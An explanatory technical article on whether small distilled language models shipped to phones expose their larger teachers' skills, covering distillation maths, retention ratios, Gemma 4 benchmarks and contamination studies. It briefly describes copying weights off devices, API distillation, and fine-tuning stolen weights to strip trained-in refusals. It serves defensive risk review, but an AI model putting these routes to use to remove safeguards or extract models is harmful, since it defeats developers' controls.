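# Whether small distilled models shipped to devices expose their teachers' capabilities

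## What a distilled on-device model is and what it could expose

A distilled on-device model is a small AI model that runs on a phone or personal computer and was trained with help from a much larger one. Customers receive the small model as a file on their own hardware, while the larger model normally stays on its owner's servers, where customers can send it requests but cannot copy it. In June 2026, for example, Apple announced two language models that run on its devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, as saying that the company refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Google does not publish the weights of Gemini, its family of large models.

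Anyone who owns one of these devices therefore has a model file distilled from Gemini. Before shipping such a file, a company has to work out how much of the large model's ability it contains, and what someone who copied it could do or find out.

### What the file contains

Most of the file is weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. For counting purposes, a parameter is the same as a weight. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Apple's previous generation of models had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, according to their technical report (Apple, 2025). At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, then the software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

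Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it offline, read every logit and alter the weights without permission. The operator of an online service keeps more control because it can log requests, refuse them or close an account. Copying the weights off a device is weight extraction. Security researchers often use the similar phrase "model extraction" to mean training an imitation on answers collected from another developer's online service. A clearer name for that is API distillation, after the application programming interface (API) through which outside software sends requests to the service. Open-weight models require no extraction because their developers publish the weights for download.

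Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and decline certain requests. Someone who has extracted the weights can also fine-tune the model, and can use this to remove refusals the developer trained into it.

Phones have little memory, so developers quantise models for them, storing each weight with fewer bits. Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Large Models for Small Devices* that a model with 7 billion weights needs 28 GB at 32 bits per weight, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Apple's 2025 on-device model uses 2 bits for most of its roughly 3 billion weights, or about 0.75 GB. Such coarse rounding reduces quality. Apple recovers some of the loss by simulating the rounding during training, and some with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared base model.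 Other adapters specialise the base model for one task, such as summarising email, and the phone swaps them in as needed.

A model's active parameters, the ones it uses for a given request, can also understate how much someone could extract from a device. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters per request and keeps the rest in flash storage, but a person who extracted the model would have all 20 billion.

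### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large model, the teacher. The method is older than today's language models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) started from the observation that a trained classifier assigns a probability to every wrong answer as well as the right one, and that these small probabilities carry information. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to make that mistake than to take the BMW for a carrot.

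A confident teacher makes such differences hard to see, because nearly all the probability sits on one answer. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary calculation. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution and brings up the small probabilities. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to $T = 1$ for use. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a weighted average of two terms:

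$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the student's, and $y$ assigns probability 1 to the correct answer. The cross-entropy $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \ln b_i$ grows as $b$ departs from $a$. Hinton and colleagues found that giving the correct-answer term a considerably lower weight generally works best. The adjustments from softened targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the terms in balance when the temperature changes.

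The example below uses the sentence "She poured the coffee into a …", a three-word vocabulary and invented logits. The student already gives "cup" the highest logit but gives "mug" and "shoe" the same lower logit.

| Word | Teacher logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student logit | Student, T = 2 | Push from the correct word alone | Push from the soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
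| cup | 6 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 3 | 0.576 | +0.21 | +0.26 |
| mug | 4 | 0.119 | 0.260 | 1 | 0.212 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| shoe | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 1 | 0.212 | −0.11 | −0.35 |

At $T = 2$ the cross-entropy between teacher and student is 0.846. The student's ordinary probability for "cup" is 0.787, so the second term is $-\ln 0.787 = 0.240$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the loss is $0.9 \times 4 \times 0.846 + 0.1 \times 0.240 \approx 3.07$. A perfect copy of the teacher would still have a soft cross-entropy of 0.714, which is the teacher's own uncertainty, so only the remaining 0.132 measures disagreement between student and teacher.

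The last two columns show which way each kind of training moves the student's logits. Training on only the correct word lowers the logits for "mug" and "shoe" by the same amount. Training on the soft probabilities raises "mug" and lowers "shoe" sharply, so the student learns from one sentence that a mug is a plausible container for coffee, even though the correct answer was "cup".

Experiments on handwritten digits in 2015 show how much this can matter. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained alone without regularisation, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training material. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they corrected a single number, the student's built-in bias against answering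 "3", it misread 14. A student can thus learn a category from the probabilities attached to *other* examples, so deleting the examples about a subject may not keep it out of the student. The experiment covered only ten digits and used full probability tables, so it can't provide a percentage for language models.

Matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to its logits and, in the method's plain form, a vocabulary shared by teacher and student (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). A company distilling its own large model has access to the logits, but an outsider typically gets only text.

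Another form of distillation uses only the teacher's text. The developer sends prompts to the teacher and trains the student to predict the answers token by token, as if people had written them. The student gets less information from each example this way. In the coffee sentence, an ordinary sample from the teacher would read "cup" most of the time, "mug" about once in eight answers and "shoe" about once in 460, so the student would need a great many samples to recover the teacher's preferences. But the developer can inspect and filter the text before using it. In its 2024 report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple describes having its server model summarize emails, messages and notifications, discarding most of the summaries with automatic filters, and training an on-device adapter on the rest.

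Both methods usually train the student on text it didn't produce, but in use the student must continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a 2011 result from imitation learning: if a learner errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's examples, its accumulated error over $n$ steps can grow in the worst case as $\epsilon n^2$, so doubling the length quadruples the error. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write an answer and the teacher grade it.

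In a common version, the grade for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's. If the student in the example had written "shoe", the grade would be $\ln(0.0022/0.1065) \approx -3.9$, and training would sharply reduce that word's probability. For "mug", the grade would be about +0.1. Song and Zheng point out that a bad grade for "shoe" does not identify the better word, so some methods also supply the teacher's top alternatives. A capable teacher can also give poor guidance when the student's text has already gone wrong.

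Subramanya's reference to "outputs" fits any of these methods. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the specific training data and methods as undisclosed and does not specify which Gemini models were involved.

### Pruning, training alone, and why products mix methods

A developer can make a small model without distillation, either by training one from scratch on ordinary text, where the only target at each position is the token that actually came next, or by pruning a larger trained model, which means removing the parts that seem to matter least. The difference between pruning and distillation directly affects exposure, because a pruned model starts with some of the larger model's weights, while a purely distilled student has its own weights and learns only the larger model's behaviour.

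Pruning alone is risky for models of around a billion parameters. When Das and colleagues removed as little as 1% of certain internal channels from models of this size, quality fell substantially in all three model families they tried. One family lost 16 points on a standard question-answering test, and fine-tuning afterwards recovered only part of such losses.

Apple's 2024 on-device model combined pruning, distillation, quantisation and adapters. Apple pruned a 6.4-billion-parameter model, then trained the smaller model on 6.3 trillion tokens. Each training target gave 0.9 of the weight to the teacher's most likely token and the rest to the true next token. Apple then quantised the model to an average of 3.7 bits per weight so it would fit in memory, and added adapters of some tens of megabytes each to fit it to particular features. Apple credits starting from a pruned model with a gain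 of 0–2% on benchmarks, and distillation with gains of about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and about 3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A year later Apple dropped the pruning and used a distillation loss only for the last tenth of the main training run.

Those gains are small compared with the 2024 student's total MMLU score of 61.4, so most of what it could do on that exam evidently came from the text it was trained on. A student's skill therefore doesn't necessarily come from its teacher, and only a comparison with the same small model trained without the teacher can show whether it does. For some purposes the origin hardly matters, because a dangerous skill is just as dangerous if the student learned it from the open web.

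### What "expose" can mean

People who worry that a small model exposes its teacher may have quite different things in mind.

The most obvious concern is that the student can do some of what the teacher does, so an attacker who copies the file could use those skills without an operator monitoring them. Equal benchmark scores do not establish that the student and teacher are equally capable or equally cautious. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes distillation as a "lossy projection" because training makes the student match the teacher on whatever it measures and leaves other behaviour unconstrained. One study of code models that Wang cites found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher that accuracy scores had missed. Wang's list of possible losses also includes resistance to attempts to get around refusals, so a student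 could keep a skill and lose some of the restraint that came with it.

An extracted student might also help an attacker copy more of the teacher. Because it already resembles the teacher, it might give the attacker a head start on distilling the teacher through its API. Testing would be needed to determine whether it is a better starting point than the open-weight models the attacker could download for free.

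Finally, the student may reveal facts about the teacher, such as which model it was, how its developer set it up, or what text it was trained on. Wang reports studies in which students inherited memorised passages from their teachers, along with traces that let an outsider infer whether a given record was in the teacher's training data. How much leaks depends partly on the distillation objective. Even a weak student could be a problem here, since a model doesn't need to be capable to reproduce a confidential passage.

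A student model can expose its teacher in one way but not in others. Song and Zheng note that a student may closely imitate a teacher's answer style and still fall short in underlying competence. Such a student might make its teacher easy to identify while giving an attacker very little of the teacher's skill. A reviewer who asks only whether the student "exposes the teacher" will get an answer about one kind of exposure and may mistake it for an answer about all of them.

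### The decision, and the order of checks

The reviewer has to choose between shipping the model, shipping it with something removed, and keeping the feature on a server. A company can correct or withdraw a server model overnight, but it can't recall a file that someone has already copied, so it is prudent to assume that the weights will be copied. It makes sense to start with the checks that can make later ones unnecessary.

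1. Establish where the student came from: the teacher, the form of distillation, and whether any weights descend from a larger model. Public statements will not always do. In January 2026 Google (2026), in a joint statement with Apple, described the coming Apple models as "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", which could cover anything from shared weights to a batch of generated text.
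2. Test the file that will actually ship, quantised and with its adapters, and test it again after fine-tuning, since an attacker would not leave its refusals in place. The retention ratio, which is the student's score above chance divided by the larger model's score above chance on the same test, shows how much of a skill is present. The tests that matter most concern dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm.
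3. Compare the result with public models and tools. What the extracted student adds to them is the marginal gain, and where it is nil, extraction gives the attacker nothing new in that skill.
4. Check separately whether the student would make API distillation of the teacher easier and what facts about the teacher it gives away. A low score in step 2 does not answer either point.
5. Remove what the product does not need, either by data filtering, which keeps chosen material out of the training data, or by unlearning, which is training meant to take out knowledge that the model already has. Then repeat the relevant tests, fine-tuning included, because a model that no longer volunteers an answer may still contain it.

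If a dangerous skill survives the last step and still exceeds what public models offer, the feature belongs on a server.

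## Measuring how much of a teacher's skill reaches the student

A developer who wants to know what a student got from its teacher has to test three models on the same tasks: the teacher, the student and a control. The control is a model of the student's size and design that the developer trains without the teacher. All three need the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and limit on reasoning, since each of these affects scores.

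Measuring the teacher's contribution requires a control, which is a small model trained the same way but without the teacher. Otherwise, the measured gain includes everything else the developer improved. Suppose last year's small model scored 40% on a four-option test, this year's distilled one scores 55%, and the teacher scores 85% (invented numbers). The developer probably also cleaned up the training text and trained for longer. If a control with the new text and the longer training scores 52%, the teacher added 3 of the 15 points and the other changes added 12.

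The cleanest control is a model that starts from the same initial weights as the student and trains on the same text in the same order, so that only the training target differs. Training this control can take nearly as much compute as training the student. It would take less for a recipe like Apple's from 2025, which used a distillation loss only for the last tenth of the main training run, because the developer could return to the checkpoint from just before that point and repeat only the training after it.

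Distillation from text is harder to control for because the teacher's answers are the training data, so nobody can remove the teacher and keep the data. Developers have to settle for comparing the student with the model as it was before distillation, or with that earlier model after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, such as ones a program can check.

### The retention ratio

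With $S$ for the student's score, $T$ for the teacher's and $c$ for the score that guessing would earn, the retention ratio is

$$R = \frac{S - c}{T - c}$$

On a four-option test, $c$ is 25%, so the invented student above has $R = 30/60 = 50\%$. Dividing the raw scores would give 65%. By that measure, a model that scored 25% by guessing would have 29% of the teacher's skill (25/85).

The control comes in through a second fraction, the share of the gap between control and teacher that distillation closed. With $K$ for the control's score,

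$$G = \frac{S - K}{T - K}$$

In the example, $G = 3/33$, or 9%. The file contains half of the teacher's skill, but training with the teacher added very little of it. Someone assessing what a thief would get needs $S$ and $R$, because the skill is just as useful to the thief wherever it came from. $G$ helps in deciding whether to drop the teacher. Here, retraining without the teacher would lower the student's score by only 3 points.

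$R$ alone is a poor measure of danger. It falls whenever the developer compares the student with a better teacher, even though the student on the phone hasn't changed. It is also unstable when the teacher barely beats guessing, and meaningless on a scale without a true zero, such as the Elo ratings that rank competitive programmers.

### A worked example: Gemma 4

Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight models from Google DeepMind, whose model card gives scores for five sizes. The smallest, E2B, is meant for phones and similar devices. Its name refers to its 2.3 billion "effective" parameters. The file holds 5.1 billion parameters because it also includes large lookup tables, which take up storage but need little computation. The largest model has 31 billion parameters.

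Most scores in the table below come from the card. Those for IFEval, Terminal-Bench Hard and GraphWalks come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The ratios are calculated from the scores.

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | E2B | 31B | Retention ratio | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | follow explicit instructions | 0 | 94.6 | 98.9 | 96% | 90.4 |
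| MMLU-Pro | exam questions, up to ten options | 10 | 60.0 | 85.2 | 66% | 67.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | competitive programming | 0 | 44.0 | 80.0 | 55% | 29.1 |
| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | 0 | 37.5 | 89.2 | 42% | 20.8 |
| Tau2 | customer service using software tools | 0 | 24.5 | 76.9 | 32% | 16.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science, four options | 25 | 43.4 | 84.3 | 31% | 42.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | tasks on a computer's command line | 0 | 3.0 | 36.0 | 8% | 4.0 |
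| GraphWalks | trace links through a very long prompt | 0 | 4.1 | 82.3 | 5% | 32.8 |

For a single pair of models, the ratio ranges from 5% to 96%. (The top figure is somewhat generous, because a model that ignored its instructions would still satisfy a few by accident.) An average would not help a reviewer, because E2B follows instructions almost as well as the 31B model but does badly at long tasks where each step depends on the last. A reviewer also can't safely interpolate between model sizes. The next model up, E4B, has about twice as many effective parameters as E2B, and its score of 50.9 on GraphWalks raises the ratio on that test from 5% to 62%.

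The correction for guessing matters most on GPQA Diamond, where the raw scores would give a ratio of 51%. It makes almost no difference on AIME, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Some of these ratios are imprecise because the tests have few questions. GPQA Diamond has 198, which gives the 31% ratio a 95% range of roughly 19% to 43%, treating the questions as a random sample and the two models' scores as independent. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the 42% ratio could be off by some 20 points either way, and the table doesn't establish that E2B keeps more of the larger model's mathematics than of its science. The MMLU-Pro ratio is much more precise because that test has about 12,000 questions. Repeat measurements can also differ. The technical report gives E2B scores of 31.0, 34.6 and 19.7 on the three parts of Tau2, which average 28.4, not the card's 24.5, and would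 raise the ratio from 32% to 37%.

The 31B model is a larger sibling of E2B, but Google DeepMind has not said that it was E2B's teacher, and the technical report names no teacher. The report describes the main training run as similar to that of Gemma 3, the previous generation, and *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) reports that Google used distillation for every released size of Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, describes the family as "built from Gemini 3 research and technology". So it is quite possible that E2B and the 31B model are both students of a larger, unnamed model.

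The ratios would then be too high, but only by a limited amount. If the real teacher is at least as good as the 31B model on a given test, its score lies between the 31B model's and 100%. The lowest possible ratios, found by setting $T$ to 100%, are 25% on GPQA Diamond, 56% on MMLU-Pro, about 38% on AIME and just under 25% on Tau2. Uncertainty about the teacher therefore changes the GPQA Diamond ratio by at most 6 points.

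The range is narrow because the 31B model already scores near the top of the test. That is convenient, but it also makes the test a poor measure of the hardest things a teacher can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the 31B model scores 19.5% and the 12-billion-parameter model scores 5.2%. Google DeepMind gives no score for E2B.

The last column of the table shows how quickly small models improve. Gemma 3 27B came out in 2025, about a year before Gemma 4. Gemma 4 E2B matches it on graduate science and clearly beats it on mathematics, programming and tool use, with about a twelfth of the effective parameters, or about a fifth counting all parameters in the file. The comparison favors E2B because the model card marks the Gemma 3 scores as "no think", meaning that the older model answered without first writing out its reasoning. E2B also remains well behind on MMLU-Pro,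 which depends heavily on stored facts, and these take up space in a small file. Even so, a company that decided in 2025 that models under 3 billion parameters were too weak to worry about would have had to reconsider a year later.

### What teachers add in controlled experiments

The Gemma table has no control, so it can't show how much of E2B's skill came from any teacher. Measuring that requires studies in which the same team trained students with and without teachers.

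Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, did this on a large scale, mostly at Apple. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then measured each model's cross-entropy on text it had not seen, where a lower number means better prediction, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's result to within about 1%:

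$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the cross-entropies of the student and teacher, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the cross-entropy the same student would have reached without a teacher, so the formula includes the control. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data.

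The first term, $L_T$, is the teacher's cross-entropy, which falls as the teacher improves. Everything after the plus sign is the student's shortfall relative to the teacher. A bigger student or a longer training run reduces the shortfall, but a better teacher increases it, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. At first the gain from a better teacher outweighs the extra shortfall, but past a certain point a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this effect, called the capacity gap, to a difference in how well the teacher and student can learn, which depends only partly on size. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$.

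Distillation beat ordinary training when the student had a modest number of tokens to learn from, but ordinary training always caught up given enough tokens or computing power. Training a teacher just to produce one student was never worth the computing power it took.

These results are directly relevant to phones, because developers train phone models for an extremely long time relative to their size. Apple's 2024 on-device model trained on 6.3 trillion tokens, about twelve times the longest run in the study. The teacher's advantage should shrink with longer training, yet Apple still credited distillation with a gain of about 5% on the MMLU exam. The two findings may both hold, since predicting web text and passing exams are different tasks. Song and Zheng also caution that such scaling relationships concern distillation on a fixed body of text during the main training run. They may not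 carry over to students that learn from answers written by the teacher.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed*, measured exam-style accuracy. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and on six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which trained on 50 billion tokens. The control, the same student trained without a teacher on the same data in the same order and with the same random seed, averaged 40.1% over 15 tests.

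| Teacher | Teacher's average score | Student's relative gain over the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 30 billion tokens | 37.8% | +1.3% |
| 1.7B, 50 billion tokens (same as the student) | 39.9% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion tokens | 43.2% | +4.3% |
| 8B, 30 billion tokens | 42.7% | +4.3% |
| 8B, 300 billion tokens | 46.6% | +2.8% |

The strongest teacher, in the bottom row, helped the student less than a weaker version of the same teacher did. Its gain is also given in relative terms and amounts to roughly 1.1 percentage points, so distillation closed about a sixth of the 6.5-point gap between the control and the teacher. With the 300-billion-token teacher that was the same size as the student, distillation closed more than half of a much smaller gap.

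Lu and Liu tried six ways of weighting the teacher against the real text and reported the best one for each kind of test, which will have inflated the smaller gains slightly. But they found the same pattern when they used a single best weighting for all tests.

The teachers in the top two rows both helped, though the first is worse than the student would have been alone and the second is only equal to it. So even a gain over a proper control doesn't prove that the teacher passed on skills the student lacked. Matching a spread of probabilities can be a better way to learn from the same text, wherever the probabilities come from. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested an extreme case by replacing the teacher with one that gives every answer the same probability and therefore contains no knowledge.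 Across more than 4,000 small image, audio and text models, this empty teacher frequently produced the largest improvements in accuracy.

That result may not hold for large language models, since the experiment's text models were tiny and trained on Shakespeare. But the method is useful. Mason-Williams and colleagues also checked how often student and teacher gave the same answer, compared with models trained without the teacher. Where they found real transfer, the student had often come to share the teacher's *mistakes* more than its correct answers. Two models can be right for independent reasons, so shared mistakes are better evidence of transfer.

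Distillation can make a student worse at some skills than training without a teacher. Yuan and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same text with and without a teacher. The model trained without one was better at hard reasoning, mathematics and knowledge-heavy questions, while the distilled model was better at common sense, retrieving facts, short reading comprehension and some kinds of programming. The undistilled model's lead widened when the researchers allowed many attempts at each question, which is a realistic condition for stolen weights because whoever holds them can run the model as often as they like.

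### Do students only copy the teacher's style?

A well-known objection is that students mostly copy their teacher's style. If so, a student trained on the teacher's text exposes hardly any of the teacher's ability, even if the student seems impressive in conversation.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated the imitation as equal or better about 70% of the time. Yet on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the models did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more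 ChatGPT answers didn't.

In one example, the researchers asked about a machine learning technique. The imitator's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but almost everything in it was false. The crowd workers lacked both the time and the expertise to catch errors like these.

Gudibande and colleagues found an exception. When they trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one narrow kind of question, facts about Wikipedia subjects, its accuracy on those questions rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. Their negative result was about copying all of ChatGPT's abilities at once from a small sample spread over many kinds of question.

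In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published much stronger evidence that ability can pass through text. Its large model R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples curated with R1 to fine-tune existing open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. R1 scored 79.8%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), so the retention ratio is 91%. Each AIME answer is a single number, so a confident tone can't raise the score.

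DeepSeek also had a rough control, the same 32-billion-parameter base model trained by reinforcement learning with no teacher. It performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, which scored 50.0% on the same competition. If the control's score is taken as 50%, distillation closed about three quarters of the gap to R1. The exact fraction is uncertain because the competition has only 30 questions, and the control and the student were trained by entirely different methods. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports a clear lead for the student on every benchmark in the comparison, including science and programming.

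The difference from 2023 probably has several causes. DeepSeek's students saw full worked solutions, while the earlier imitators mostly saw finished answers. DeepSeek's students also started from much better base models and concentrated on subjects with checkable answers. Neither study separates the effects of these factors. The style objection doesn't justify assuming that a student trained "only on outputs" is harmless, but it does rule out using chat users' preference ratings to measure how much ability a model has.

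DeepSeek's students are now mainly of historical interest. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. Gemma 4's E4B, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, scores 58.6%, and Gemma 4's 31B model, about the same size as DeepSeek's student, scores 84.3%.

### How the measurement goes wrong

The best-known cause of misleading scores is contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training. Developers usually check for it by searching the training text for the questions, and Google DeepMind reports filtering Gemma 4's data for this purpose. Such a search can't detect contamination that reaches the student through its teacher.

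Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, showed this by deliberately contaminating teachers. They fine-tuned one teacher on the main GPQA question set, which contains the GPQA Diamond questions, and another on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The students were not trained directly on either test. They were trained on the teachers' responses to unrelated general instructions, or only on number sequences the teachers had generated. For comparison, the researchers repeated the process with an uncontaminated teacher.

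| Student: Qwen3-0.6B | Before distillation | After clean teacher | After fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, general responses | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, number sequences | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, general responses | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, number sequences | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |

The ARC-Challenge results are convincing for this student. The test has 1,172 questions, so the 8-point difference between the two teachers in the top row is 94 questions. The results are weaker evidence about cheating, because the teacher had practised on the training questions and the student was tested on different ones. Some of what transferred may be real skill at the test. On GPQA the teacher had seen the actual questions, but the gains are small, at 10 questions out of 198 with general responses and 3 with number sequences, which could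 easily be chance. The effect also depends on the model. Students from the Gemma family gained practically nothing on ARC-Challenge, though their teacher and several of them already scored high on it.

In these experiments, contamination through a teacher adds only a few points to a student's score, but it can still make a retention ratio meaningless. The GPQA teacher scored 24.2% before its fine-tuning, no better than guessing, and 56.6% afterwards. Measured against the second score, the student in the third row has a retention ratio of 20%, even though the teacher never had the scientific skill that the ratio is supposed to measure.

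The best protection against test questions appearing in the training data is a test written after the teacher finished training. The text for Gemma 4's main training run ends in January 2025, so it could include GPQA, which has been online since 2023, but can't include the 2026 AIME questions. Later fine-tuning data could still have included newer questions. A developer with access to the teacher can check both models' training dates, write new questions and keep them offline.

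Narrow tests cause a different kind of error. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other groups had built by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled student. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Two other models did better on the 2024 AIME questions, but most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 questions, so testing on the 2024 questions alone would have overestimated what those students could do. Only one model improved reliably on all the tests.

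Narrow tests also produce underestimates, which are the worse mistake in a safety review. A reviewer who looked only at E2B's GraphWalks score would think it had almost none of the larger model's ability, but it keeps more than half on competitive programming. The tests have to cover the skills that would matter if someone misused the model.

The last problem arises when outsiders can't identify the teacher. Apple has not said which Gemini models it used for its 2026 on-device models, so outsiders don't know $T$ and can't calculate $R$ exactly. Apple and Google can, and a reviewer with access to either company should ask for $R$ along with the control's figure. Others can set $T$ to 100% to get a lower bound, as in the Gemma example, but should give most weight to the student's own scores, which can be measured without the teacher.

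Even a control model trained without a designated teacher may have learned from one, because recent web text contains a great deal of writing by language models, including worked solutions. To address this, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024. OpenAI had not yet released o1, the first reasoning model, so the training text could not have contained solutions from reasoning models. Qwen2-Math-7B still learned to reason well enough to score 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, beating GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model. An old base model makes a cleaner control than a new one, but it is also weaker for reasons unrelated to the teacher.

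## Estimating how much factual knowledge fits in a phone-sized model

Gemma 4's E2B beat a much larger, older model on mathematics and programming but not on MMLU-Pro, where stored facts matter more. This is generally to be expected because a procedure such as long division takes up a fixed amount of space and works on any number of problems, including ones the model has never seen. A fact such as the year a particular university opened answers only one question, and a model can know it only by storing it, since it can't be worked out from other facts.

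Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives a rough size for such a fact. If a founding year could plausibly be any of 500 years, specifying the right one takes $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits, and better training methods can't reduce that. Li tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on questions that ranged from famous facts to very obscure ones. Among models of the same size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge per parameter had grown as fast as reasoning ability per parameter reportedly has, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Scores depended much more on size, rising about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

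Some of that link with size comes from how the test questions were chosen. Li sorted them using six reference models of increasing size, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This selection is a less obvious explanation for why newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

### Distillation can pass on reasoning and hold back facts

He, Yen and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. Their students had 1 billion parameters and came from OLMo-2, an open model family whose intermediate checkpoints are public. Some students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others started from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on 60 billion more. This later phase, in which developers use a smaller and more carefully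 chosen body of text, is called mid-training. Both groups trained on the same mix of text, and the teachers were instruction-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

For students trained from scratch, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, distillation improved reasoning, but no setting matched ordinary training on factual recall. The table shows average scores with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, some calculated from the individual test results. Standard distillation here weights the teacher and the real text equally.

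| Stage and method | Reasoning | Recalling facts, no options given | Multiple-choice knowledge and common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training: no teacher | 26.1 | 30.3 | 41.3 |
| After mid-training: standard distillation | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| After mid-training: Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 49.3 |
| After final fine-tuning: no teacher | 38.5 | 27.5 | 39.6 |
| After final fine-tuning: standard distillation | 45.7 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
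| After final fine-tuning: Switch Distillation | 50.6 | 28.2 | 47.4 |

The 1.3-point loss of recall is small and disappears after the final fine-tuning. The last column matters more for a reviewer, because standard distillation raised multiple-choice scores by almost 6 points while the student got slightly worse at producing facts without answer options. Anyone who measured knowledge only by multiple choice would have concluded that the teacher had passed on a lot of facts.

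He and colleagues trace the effect to the teacher's confidence. They sorted factual questions into five equal groups by the teacher's uncertainty at the start of the answer. By the end of its main training, the student could already answer 67% of the questions in the group where the teacher was most confident, and 5% in the group where it was least confident. Most of the facts left for mid-training were therefore ones for which the teacher's predictions were a poor guide. Suppose the text gives a bridge's opening year as 1931 and the teacher spreads its probability over several decades. Ordinary training pushes the student towards 1931. With distillation, half of the training signal pushes it towards the teacher's spread instead. For the facts on which the teacher was least certain, He and colleagues measured a push towards the right answer about half as strong as in ordinary training.

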